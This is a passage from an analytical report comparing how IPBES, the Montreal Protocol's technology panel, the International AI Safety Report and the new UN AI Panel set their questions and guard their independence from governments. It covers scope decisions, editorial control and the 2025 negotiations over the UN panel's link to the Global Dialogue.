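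The plenary nevertheless followed the advice of the Expert Panel and the Bureau and commissioned nothing. The United States had announced its withdrawal, and IPBES needed to raise another $2.5 million a year. Some delegates also wanted governments to make more use of existing reports. David Obura, who chairs IPBES, pointed out that the UN had just set up a separate panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Governments will consider a new proposal in the second half of 2027, more than two years after the call closed.

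### How the ozone parties ask questions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of substances that damage the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the member countries, called the parties, to review those limits at least every four years and to convene expert panels to supply the evidence. One panel covers the ozone layer, and another covers the effects of its depletion on health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), covers substitutes for the controlled substances and what they cost. The parties can also ask any panel specific questions at their yearly meeting.

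The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the parties, describes the process in *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. The parties adopt a numbered decision stating what they want to know and by when. TEAP passes the question to one of five standing committees, each with about 20 specialists in a field such as foams or refrigeration, or sets up a task force that usually lasts no more than a year. TEAP normally finishes its main reports by May or June. A working group of all the parties discusses them in June or July, and the parties consider the matter at their meeting near the end of the year, when they may change the rules, ask a follow-up question or do nothing. TEAP (2026) lists most of the contents of its latest reports by the decision each one answers.

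The panels can take up some questions without the agreement of the whole meeting. Any government that suspects a new substance of harming the ozone layer can notify the secretariat, and two of the panels must then report on it to the next meeting. In its yearly report, TEAP can also raise matters that nobody has asked about.

Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the parties appoint them for up to four years at a time, aiming for about half from developing countries. Nobody who represents a government under the protocol may serve, and members take no instructions from governments, companies or anyone else. Every year they must declare any patents, shares and jobs that bear on the work. They write their reports by consensus and must reflect minority views. The parties do not approve the text. TEAP reviews each committee's report and sends it to the parties unchanged, apart from corrections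 that the committee's leaders have accepted.

Under its terms of reference, which the parties last revised in 2012, TEAP "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". It also does not judge the merits of countries' national plans. It can make technical recommendations only when the parties ask for them. For example, a country that wants to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide, after its phase-out date must submit its case by 24 January. A TEAP committee checks whether the case meets the agreed criteria and recommends an answer, and the parties decide. On wider questions, TEAP sets out the options.

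TEAP has a sound reason for this restraint. One refrigerant may warm the climate less but catch fire more easily, while another is safe but expensive. Engineers can measure each of these properties, but it is a political question how much fire risk a crowded city should accept for the sake of the climate. If TEAP answered it, a government that disliked the answer could dismiss the measurements too. The drawback is that small countries may have nobody on staff to weigh the options TEAP lists.

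### The requests on alternatives to hydrofluorocarbons

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. Industry had adopted them as replacements for the chemicals the protocol was phasing out, so the treaty's success was adding to global warming. When the parties met in Bali in November 2011, the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed an amendment to cut HFCs, and Micronesia proposed another. IISD reported that India, China, Argentina and some others opposed the proposals so strongly that they never reached a contact group, a small session in which delegates negotiate a text.

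The delegates' contact group on alternatives to ozone-depleting substances was still at work on the third day, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *COP 9/MOP 23 Highlights* (2011). It led to *Decision XXIII/9*, in which the parties asked TEAP about alternatives to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older group of ozone-depleting chemicals. They wanted to know what the alternatives cost, how feasible they were, how much of each was coming into use and which worked in very hot climates.

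HFCs do not appear in the text of that decision, but they were a large part of its subject, because anyone replacing an HCFC could choose either an HFC or a substitute less harmful to the climate. The wording probably made it easier for governments that refused to negotiate over HFCs to accept a request for facts about them. Even so, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 21–25 November 2011* (2011) noted that some delegates called the meeting one of the most difficult and tiresome in the protocol's recent history.

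TEAP completed its 106-page response in May 2012, covering refrigeration and air conditioning, foams, fire protection and solvents (summarised in IISD 2012). The parties made similar requests in 2012 and 2013. In the 2013 request, *Decision XXV/5*, they also took note of the IPCC's new report on the physical science of climate change. By then the dispute had reached heads of government. Just before the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, visited Washington, the United States pressed for a faster decision on HFCs. The Hindu reported that this backfired, with India warning about the cost of the transition and about who would control the replacement technology.

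The parties made their fourth request, *Decision XXVI/9*, in November 2014, and it was much more demanding. TEAP had to judge whether each alternative was:

- commercially available
- technically proven
- environmentally sound
- economically viable and cost effective
- safe in densely populated cities, given the risks of fire and poisoning
- easy to service and maintain.

The panel also had to revise its forecasts of demand and pay particular attention to energy efficiency and hot climates. In the same decision, three years after Bali, the parties included HFCs in the text by calling a workshop on "all issues in relation to hydrofluorocarbon management".

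TEAP worked to a tight timetable. It set up a task force in February 2015 for a meeting in Bangkok that April, according to UNEP's *Decision XXVI/9 Task Force Report Additional Information on Alternatives to ODS* (2015), and followed up with reports in June and September. In the September report, TEAP (2015) treated no criterion as more important than another and set no numerical pass mark, so governments had to decide for themselves how to weigh safety against cost or climate.

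The choice of criteria was political too. Each test the parties added gave alternatives another way to fail, which would have suited a government that wanted to keep using HFCs. But the tests also reflected real problems. A country with 45 °C summers and few trained technicians needs to know whether a flammable refrigerant will work there before signing a treaty that depends on it.

In Kigali in October 2016, the parties agreed to cut the production and consumption of HFCs by 80 to 85% by the late 2040s. They told TEAP to review the alternatives to HFCs in 2022 and every five years thereafter, using the criteria from the 2014 request. They also created an exemption for hot climates, which they had asked about since 2011, and required separate reviews of it.

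It is hard to say how much TEAP's reports contributed to this outcome, since diplomatic pressure was building at the same time. The Hindu mentioned a G20 declaration that had already moved India and China closer to a deal. Some governments may also have kept asking for reports in order to put off a decision. Four requests on much the same subject in four years fit that explanation as well as they fit a wish to know more. Either way, by 2016 the governments had several years of reports on which substitutes existed, what they cost and where they did not work.

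### What each procedure protects

Rejected requests are easier to trace at IPBES than among the ozone parties. IPBES publishes every submission, so anyone can find out that three countries asked for an assessment of freshwater ecosystems in 2018 and did not get one. The ozone parties' decisions contain only the questions they agreed to ask, so a reader has to search the reports of their meetings to find the ones they turned down.

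The ranking is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The ten criteria have no weights, so the experts could defend several different orders. IPBES said it chose the three successful themes in 2018 because they met all the criteria, but it gave mostly timing and limited capacity as its reasons for deferring the other two. The plenary also elects the experts who do the ranking. However, the ranked list comes out twelve weeks before governments meet, so they cannot easily pass over a top-ranked topic in secret. Parkhurst asks for roughly this openness from politicians who choose between questions.

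The ozone system better protects findings from changes by governments. Its parties cannot rewrite the reports they request, whereas IPBES's member governments negotiate its summaries in detail. Participants called the December 2024 IPBES plenary unprecedentedly challenging, largely because of the assessment linking biodiversity with water, food and health. Governments had chosen that subject through the full procedure five years earlier.

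### Yearly questions and long assessments

The difference in speed affects what governments can usefully ask. A party to the Montreal Protocol that gets a vague answer in May can help draft a sharper question by the end of the year. The HFC requests developed this way, from four general questions to six tests for each alternative. A government that regrets the wording of an IPBES request may wait years for another chance. IPBES's "fast-track" format has helped less than its name suggests. Governments approved the scope of the fast-track business assessment in July 2022 and its summary three and a half years later, though such assessments cost half as much as standard ones.

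TEAP can work quickly because its questions are narrow and its committees already know their industries. The causes of biodiversity loss are too broad for volunteers to cover well in a six-month report. A yearly cycle also gives governments a chance each year to steer the experts or take up their time. The UN AI Panel also reports yearly, but its subject is closer in breadth to biodiversity than to refrigerants.

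The parties to the Montreal Protocol send narrow questions to the ozone panels from one year to the next and leave the broad review to the four-yearly assessments. They usually choose the topics for the next assessments in the year the last ones arrive, so the panels have about four years to prepare.

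## The International AI Safety Report: a report commissioned by summits

Countries agreed at a summit to support the International AI Safety Report, and the host country picked its chair, who has had final say over its contents. The report has no treaty behind it and no plenary of governments. Governments can delete sentences from an IPCC summary, but not from this report. They mostly influenced it before writing began, by agreeing that it would cover only the most advanced AI, and mainly its risks.

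### The Bletchley commission

The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 29 countries there and the European Union agreed to support a scientific report on "frontier AI", which the summit defined as models that can do many kinds of task and at least match the most capable models of the day.

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement that the summit's chair issued on 2 November, sets out the terms of the commission. The commissioned report would have a "narrowly defined scope", limited to the latest research on what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. Its writers would summarise existing work and identify priorities for new research, but would not recommend policies. They had to publish before the next summit, which took place six months later.

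The same statement announced that the UK had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the report. Other countries could nominate advisers but had no vote on the chair, whereas the IPCC's member governments elect its leaders. In a UK government press release of May 2024, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described the choice as her own ("When I commissioned Professor Bengio").

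The commission covered only frontier AI, although the countries had raised wider concerns a day earlier. In the Bletchley Declaration, they recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

### What the scope left out

The first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 as an interim report. It replaced "frontier AI" with "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so. The new term changed little, because the report concentrated on systems at least as capable as the best available.

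This choice excluded "narrow AI", which developers train for one task or a few similar ones. Bengio acknowledged that narrow systems can cause biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical advice, and said he had left them out because time was short. Eight months later, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) left them out again, this time because general-purpose AI had advanced fastest and researchers understood its risks less well.

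The report's scope can include one harm and exclude a very similar one. If two employers unfairly reject the same applicant, one using software built only to rank CVs and the other using a chatbot, only the second case is within scope.

Bengio also left military uses to other forums, and the UN AI Panel's mandate excludes them too.

The benefits of AI were a larger omission. Bengio called them "vast" but beyond the report's scope, and warned that sound policy has to weigh them against the risks. A health minister deciding whether to allow AI in clinics could learn from the report how the systems fail, but not how many patients they help. This is an example of what Parkhurst calls issue bias. Bengio did disclose the omission in the opening pages, which is part of what Parkhurst asks for.

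The scope also affects which new studies the report encourages. Every section of the 2026 edition lists gaps in the evidence to guide future research, as the commission had asked, but a subject without a section gets no such list.

### Who controls the text

The report's editorial rules date from February 2024. The UK government said that the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired them, but the rules give governments far less power than the IPCC does. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair makes the final decisions on scope, writers and wording, and appoints a group of senior advisers.

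Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating country nominates one person. The panel must meet at least twice during the preparation of each report to comment on drafts, but it cannot require changes. In July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list, the nominees from Brazil, China and India were professors, Japan's was a Sony executive, and the United States' was a lawyer from its Commerce Department. The Irish nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Research Ireland, described himself as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025).

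The panel had some influence on the questions at first. In the interim report, Bengio thanked its members for "initially shaping the report's scope" before they commented on the full draft. Editions since October 2025 describe the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only".

When panel members disagree with the text, the chair tries to reach consensus and then decides. A member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. In the interim report, only Seoighe's objections appear in such an appendix. He found the tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He wanted future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and he called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

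At the IPCC, one delegation with objections like these could have held up the summary for hours. Here the objections took up less than a page at the back. This protects the scientists' text, but it also means a government gains little by objecting. The January 2025 report has no appendix of differing views, and human rights assessments did not get their own section.

The writers give more prominence to disagreement among scientists. Under the report's rules, they must explain where and why experts disagree, and Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* treated this as the main news of the interim edition. In January 2025, Bengio reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI within several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the consequences would be so severe.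 If delegates had needed to agree on the wording, they would probably have settled for something vaguer.

The secretariat has less formal power than the chair but works more with the text day to day than any panel member. It advises on who should write the report, assembles the panel, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. The UK government houses it in its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and staff at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, share the work. According to Bengio, the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence. But the institute's job is to study the risks of advanced AI, so its staff are unlikely to tell the chair that the report overemphasizes those risks. The UK government has said it will keep the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

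Bengio kept AI companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but later invited their evidence because they do much of the relevant research. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the January 2025 report, and OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition. The report's writers decide which of the companies' comments to accept. In the interim report's reference list, an asterisk marks work published by AI companies or written mostly by their employees, so readers can see how much of the evidence comes from the industry being assessed.

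### The editions and the summits

The summits' names and themes shifted from safety at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in India, while the report's scope changed in a different direction.

| Edition | Summit it preceded | What it covered | Countries on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Seoul | 13 risks of general-purpose AI | 30 |
| Full report, January 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | The same 13 risks, and the effect of releasing models for anyone to download | 30 |
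| First update, October 2025 | None | New capabilities and what they mean for biological risks, cyberattacks, jobs and human oversight | 30 |
| Second update, November 2025 | None | Technical safeguards and risk management | 30 |
| Second full report, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | Eight "emerging risks" | 29 |

The first two editions went well beyond the narrow commission. Besides cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, they had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration, the environment and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that do not. Bengio thought the interim report had dealt too briefly with that gap and with the environment. In the January 2025 report, the environmental section grew from a page or two to about eleven pages, which made it slightly longer than the section on loss of control.

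The fuller coverage probably owed more to the extra months than to the new theme of the Paris summit, whose declaration called for AI to be inclusive and sustainable as well as safe. Bengio had already promised more on both subjects in May 2024, and blamed the short timetable for their brief treatment.

A year later, none of those six subjects had its own section. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 report to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities. They kept seven of the old subjects and added one, AI's effect on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. They also added a section on helping society withstand AI-related harm, in the part on risk management. Bengio attributed the narrower scope to "extensive consultation" but did not say in his foreword whom he had consulted. There are no published submissions, like those IPBES has, to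 show which governments asked for the environment to be kept or dropped.

The report moved back towards what countries had asked for in 2023 as their summits were moving away from it. The ministers' forewords followed the summits more closely than the report did. In January 2025 the British and French ministers wrote that people would not adopt AI without safety. In 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, looked forward to opportunity and growth for every nation. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, titled his foreword "Enabling equitable access to AI for all" and called for fair access to computing power and data. The report had just dropped its section on the gap between countries, where fair access would have fitted best.

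The two key updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* were not written for a summit. In the first, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained that one report a year could not keep up with the field. Evidence collection for the 2025 report had ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were well above any earlier model's. Bengio had to add a note asking readers to keep this in mind throughout the report. For the second update, the writers chose risk management, a subject that changes almost as quickly.

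Because the report is independent of the summits' themes, it may get less attention at the summits. In *2025 AI Safety Report*, seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington, Knott noted that the January report should have informed the discussion in Paris and added, "that didn't happen!" The Straits Times described a summit that gave safety a lower priority, partly because France wanted to promote its own companies but mainly because of American pressure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the report's senior advisers, complained that the summit had turned to commercial opportunities instead. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the report had become less salient without any change in its science. Digital ministers did discuss the 2026 edition's findings with Bengio in at least one session, which Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises.

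### Who backed each edition

A government that backs the International AI Safety Report commits to very little. It nominates a panel member, who may comment and is supposed to promote the findings at home. Every edition carries a disclaimer that the contents do not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported the work.

Thirty countries backed the interim report, the 29 from the Bletchley summit plus New Zealand. The EU and the UN also sent nominees, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, joined them for the full report. China and the United States both took part, which is rare for international projects on AI.

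The United States was on the membership list in July 2025, and the November update still counted 30 countries. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list. Bengio and colleagues described the new panel as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true only if one counts the EU, the OECD and the UN. On Bengio's website, they gave the number of countries as 29.

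Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. It gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's question about it. It may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments generally, as it did from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. A year earlier it had refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reported the vice president's warning that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". That argument does not explain the later refusal, because the report recommends no policies, while the declaration set political goals.

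The refusal did not delay publication or remove a chapter. Only months before, the United States and a few other governments had blocked UNEP's summary for policymakers. The International AI Safety Report does not ask governments to approve it, so they cannot veto it in this way, but they are also not bound to accept its findings later.

### The case against a narrow scope, and the reply

Critics of the mandate argue that a safety summit was bound to commission a report on dangers, particularly those of the newest systems. Seoighe's objections suggest the same, as does Pouget and colleagues' warning about reports confined to advanced AI. Countries with little AI of their own may also worry about depending on a few foreign companies. Vaishnaw wrote in 2026 that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion. He also listed concentration of power among the report's subjects, although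 the report has no section on it.

The criticism is too strong if it means that the report ignores present harm. Even the 2026 edition has sections on scams and fake sexual images, wrong answers from chatbots, and jobs. The criticism is more convincing about bias, which Bengio called a well-evidenced problem in 2024. The 2026 edition has no section on bias but still has one on loss of control, which the report says current systems cannot yet bring about.

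Bengio argues that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest. Bengio and colleagues add that governments face their hardest choices there, because rules adopted early may prove useless and waiting for proof may leave too little time to act. That is a good reason to study frontier risks, and governments have few other sources that collect the evidence in one volume.

It is less clear that the narrow scope made the work rigorous. Judging by the contents pages, the interim report averaged less than two pages on each of its 13 risks, the January 2025 report nearly seven on each of the same 13, and the 2026 report between six and seven on each of eight. Page layouts differ, and length is only a rough sign of care. Still, more time and more writers seem to have added more depth than dropping subjects did. The narrower scope also did not give the writers firmer evidence. They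 say the evidence on risks that may come with future systems consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

### Overlap with the UN AI Panel

A second argument for the narrow scope is that another body can now cover the rest. Under its 2023 commission, the report was already meant to complement the UN's work on AI, and Bengio and colleagues list the UN AI Panel among the assessments that consider AI's broader effects. This division of labour resembles the one Pouget and colleagues had recommended.

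Bengio works on both sides of that division. He co-chairs the UN AI Panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Mila announced that the two had led the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The UN has also been represented on the Safety Report's advisory panel from the beginning by its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill.

Bengio is therefore well placed to prevent the two bodies from duplicating work, but the public assurance that they will not also comes from him and his co-writers, who gave it before the UN AI Panel had published anything. Neither the Safety Report's rules nor the panel's mandate requires the panel to cover bias, copyright or the other subjects that the Safety Report dropped, so some subjects could be covered by neither body.

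Having Bengio lead both reports also makes them less useful as checks on each other. If both found that a risk was growing, a sceptical government could object that the same person had led both. The objection would be weaker against the UN AI Panel, where he is one of 40 members and a co-chair, than against the Safety Report, where he has the final say.

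## Negotiating the link between the UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025

When governments set up the UN AI Panel, they had to decide whether its partner forum, the Global Dialogue, could suggest topics to the scientists. The first three texts they discussed in 2025 allowed this. The fourth text, in June, omitted the provision, and no later text restored it. Governments could still address the panel at meetings of the General Assembly, and they kept several less direct ways to influence what it studies.

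UN member states had agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, but had not settled how either would work. Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, led the talks as co-facilitators, running the consultations and writing the drafts. Their *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025) of 29 January asked governments what the relationship between the two bodies should be.

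### How the provision changed

| Text | Could the Dialogue suggest topics? | Separate route for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | Yes, on "potential areas of assessment" | None |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Yes, its Co-Chairs would pass on participants' suggestions | The Assembly would elect 40 advisers, serving in a personal capacity |
| First revision, 15 May | Yes, in the same way | A "Plenary on AI" would meet twice a year and give input |
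| Second revision, 4 June | No provision | One Assembly meeting a year "to hear views" |
| Third revision, 24 June | No provision | Up to two such meetings a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | No provision | The same, with the panel's Co-Chairs attending |
| Adopted resolution, 26 August | No provision | The same |

The co-facilitators gave their first answer in the *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which summarized the views they had heard from governments and others. They then turned these ideas into a zero draft, the UN's term for the first full draft of a resolution. The International Chamber of Commerce reproduced the draft paragraph by paragraph in its written response. Under paragraph 20 of the draft, the Dialogue's two Co-Chairs would have to tell the panel's Co-Chairs about any suggestions from participants that were "relevant to their work". Under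 paragraph 9, a committee of 20 experts would "define research areas".

Any minister, company or charity at the Dialogue could therefore have raised a question, and the experts could have ignored it. IPBES treats suggestions from non-governmental bodies in much the same way, but it publishes them all. Under the zero draft, the Dialogue's Co-Chairs would have decided which suggestions were relevant and would not have had to publish the ones they passed to the experts.

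In May the co-facilitators kept this channel and added a second one, a Plenary on AI, for governments alone. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project on digital policy, describes the plenary as a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year to discuss the panel's work and provide input. The plenary would also have elected half of the 20-member committee that appointed the panel's experts, and the Secretary-General would have chosen the other half.

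The UN General Assembly draft of 4 June dropped the Plenary on AI, less than three weeks after it was introduced. It also dropped the instruction to pass on the Dialogue's suggestions. Instead, the panel would report once a year to the Assembly's ordinary plenary "to hear views". On 24 June, the co-facilitators raised this to "up to twice" a year.

### What governments wanted

The Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries for which Oweke negotiated, wanted governments to have a standing role in both bodies. In January, the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a Dialogue with a "strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to its outcomes. In a statement on 19 February, the Group of 77 (2025) proposed a panel modelled on the IPCC, with a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by states, and independent scientists in working groups.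 The Group added that the Dialogue "can, but not necessarily must" contribute to the panel's research agenda.

The same statement listed possible subjects. Five came under opportunities, including AI for the Sustainable Development Goals and efforts to close digital divides, two concerned governance, and only one, "potential risks of emerging systems", came under risks. This emphasis is almost the reverse of the International AI Safety Report's. The Group said the list was not complete, but it suggests what a government plenary with a majority of developing countries might have asked for.

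The Group also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries. That would have given governments far more direct influence on new research than they have at the IPCC or IPBES. The adopted mandate, however, covers only "existing research".

Oweke recalls that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel through which governments might influence the panel. At the adoption, Denmark's representative said on behalf of the European Union that the bloc had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU's diplomatic service made the same point in its *EU Statement* when the Assembly first met the panel's Co-Chairs in June 2026.

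According to Oweke, developing countries were asking only for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and for more say over nominations. The Group of 77 (2025) had asked for much more in March, when it called for a plenary of government representatives and a bureau elected by states, and argued that the panel had to balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility". It may have lowered its demands as the talks went on.

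The two camps also stood to gain different things from the panel's independence. A panel that reviews existing research will mostly read work from countries with large research budgets and large AI companies. Those countries can therefore expect the report to cover many of their concerns even if governments do not direct the scientists. A country with few AI researchers cannot expect this, and a political channel may be its best chance of getting a question onto the agenda. The developed countries' argument for independence could still be sincere, but they had less to lose if it succeeded.

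### Why the channel disappeared

The drafting record does not show who had the suggestion channel removed. In the *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (2025) that accompanied the June draft, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández wrote that they had used member states' proposed edits and, where states disagreed, their own "bridging proposals". They did not say which deletions came from member states and which were their own.

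Opposition from developed countries is the obvious explanation for the end of the Plenary on AI, since it was a new body of governments with a right to comment on the scientists' work. It explains less well the loss of the Dialogue's channel, which was open to everyone who attended and left the experts free to choose. The co-facilitators may have cut the channel to save space. The text went from 23 numbered paragraphs in the zero draft to 11 in the June draft, and CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) noted that the new version gave fewer details about both bodies. The developing countries had also called the Dialogue's contribution optional from the start, so they had little reason to fight for it when they were losing a plenary.

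Companies, academics and civil society had the most to lose, but they were not present when the channel was cut. In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (2025), the environmental scientist Rahimi-Midani complained that they were invited to the talks only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* calendar lists those sessions on 18 February and 2 April, two months before the cut. Governments lost the channel too, but they kept their meetings with the panel in the General Assembly, where the resolution gives no one else a role.

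### Business and civil society

Business groups liked the idea of the panel and the Dialogue informing each other. The ICC welcomed paragraph 20 and said the two should work "in tandem", with experts providing insights and the Dialogue offering the perspectives of those affected. It also wanted scientists from private companies on the panel, because many advances in AI come from those companies.

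The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, proposed the reverse. CCIA (2025) suggested that the Dialogue's Co-Chairs choose the forum's topics based on the panel's recommendations. It also asked for safeguards against "undue political interference" in the panel's work. Letting scientists tell politicians what needs discussing has some merit, but CCIA also wanted industry representatives on the panel, which would have given companies a say in what governments discussed. In the adopted text, the Co-Chairs choose the Dialogue's main topics without reference to the panel.

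Some of the lobbying concerned what the panel would study. The zero draft included identifying "capacity building gaps and model biases" among the panel's tasks. The ICC asked what "model biases" meant and suggested vaguer wording about challenges and proposed solutions. It also called intellectual property crucial to discussing AI's risks and impacts. By June, the reference to model biases was gone, along with much else in the draft, and intellectual property was never added. The panel is no longer required to study bias, but it still can because its mandate covers risks and impacts in general.

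Civil society groups were more suspicious of governments. Article 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), signed by seven organisations and three academics and policy specialists, asked for safeguards against both "corporate capture" and "state dominance". The signatories objected most to the zero draft's proposal that the Assembly elect 40 advisers. The draft said only that the advisers would "contribute" to the panel's work, and the signatories feared that the advisers could "mediate or neutralise" its findings. The co-facilitators dropped the advisers in May. The signatories also wanted experts to keep disclosing their interests after appointment, which became a requirement on 24 June.

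Most of those who wanted the panel free of political influence still had firm ideas about what it should study. The same letter called for human rights to be the foundation of the panel's work and for a clear way to bring in human rights expertise. Like the developing countries' emphasis on development, these requests concerned both the panel's subjects and its members.

### The Oxford proposal for a council of states

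Writing from Oxford in April 2025, Morse and colleagues proposed replacing the zero draft's 40 advisers with a council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four seats, the rest would be open to any country, and the leading AI powers would normally have a place. They modeled the council on the governing bodies of the UN's civil aviation agency, whose 36-state council appoints its technical commission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose 35-state board approves safety standards.

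A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would have drafted the annual report. Its members could not be current employees of a government or company, or earn substantial consulting fees from one. The four working groups would have done most of the detailed work, each publishing a report every six months.

The council could have changed the experts' wording only by a two-thirds vote. This has an advantage over consensus because four or five states could not have blocked the report the way a handful of governments blocked UNEP's summary in 2025. Morse and colleagues chose voting partly for speed, since an annual report on AI cannot wait for the kind of negotiation climate summaries go through.

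The rule gives much weaker protection against a large majority. A two-thirds majority of 40 is 27 votes, so 27 governments could rewrite a finding even if every scientist who worked on it objected. Unlike the IPCC, Morse and colleagues did not require the amended text to agree with the research behind it.

Such a majority is plausible. The Group of 77 has 134 of the Assembly's 193 members, so if the council's seats were allocated in proportion to membership, the Group would hold about 28, one more than it needed. Regional quotas and seats for the AI powers would probably lower that number, and 134 countries rarely agree on technical matters. But many of them would share an interest in the answers to some questions, such as whether rich countries' restrictions on AI chips slow development elsewhere.

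A smaller group could also have pressured the experts by threatening to reject the whole report. Approval, like amendment, needed a two-thirds majority, so 14 states could have blocked it. They could have offered to vote for the report in exchange for softer wording in one chapter.

Morse and colleagues did include a useful check on governments' influence. The working groups' reports would come out as public drafts before the council voted on the annual report, so anyone could compare the two. A government that deleted an awkward finding would have drawn attention to it. However, a similar arrangement in the US Climate Change Science Program left many scientists sceptical.

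Oddly, the proposal would have let the council request a special report on a subject but left the final decision to the chair of the relevant working group. Governments would thus have had less power over what the experts studied between annual reports than over what they concluded in them. The National Research Council had advised the opposite. Morse and colleagues would have protected independence better by letting the council set some of the questions by vote and comment on the answers only in footnotes.

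### What the adopted resolution allows

On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the co-facilitators, called the fourth revision the "final draft" in their *Letter from the Co-Facilitators*. They placed it under a silence procedure, which meant the text would stand unless someone objected by 1 p.m. the next day. The General Assembly adopted a somewhat different text without a vote on 26 August, as resolution 79/325, so presumably at least one government had objected to the July draft.

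Under that resolution, the panel has no duty to act on anyone's suggestions. The panel's Co-Chairs must hear governments' views in the Assembly, but they do not have to answer them, keep a list of them or explain why they took up one subject and not another. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs write a summary of each meeting, and the resolution neither requires nor forbids sending it to the panel. Since the panel presents its report at the Dialogue, its members can hear directly what participants want in the next report.

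Governments also have no power to approve the panel's reports. The resolution does not provide for line-by-line approval, a vote on the text or a right to add footnotes. In this respect the panel is closer to the ozone panels than to the IPCC. However, the ozone parties can require their panels to answer a specific question, a right the General Assembly did not give itself.

The panel may issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", a phrase that survived almost unchanged from the February elements paper. A government that wants a brief on, say, AI in crop forecasting can ask for one in the Assembly, but the experts decide whether to write it. They can also write briefs that no government requested. This is a strong protection for the panel, and it is easy for governments to respect because a brief they dislike does not commit them to anything.

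Governments left the panel's rules of procedure out of the text they agreed on. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary of governments decides such rules, including how experts handle conflicts of interest and prepare reports. Oweke attributes the omission to political expediency, since governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The panel's two Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs have to devise the procedures.

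That leaves the experts free to decide how they choose topics, including whether to invite requests and whether to publish them. It also leaves them without a rule to cite when someone pressures them. An IPBES expert can refer a persistent ambassador to the official procedure for requests, while a member of the UN AI Panel can say only that the panel will consider the request. Such a private conversation leaves no record unless the panel decides to keep one.

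Governments were also wary of the UN's own staff. The zero draft had the secretariat draw on the UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO, but by June the text no longer named them. Oweke recalls that UN agencies compete for mandates and donor money, and that governments wanted them to provide administrative support without advising on the panel's reports. A secretariat run by one agency could easily have favoured the subjects that agency works on.

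### The influence that remains

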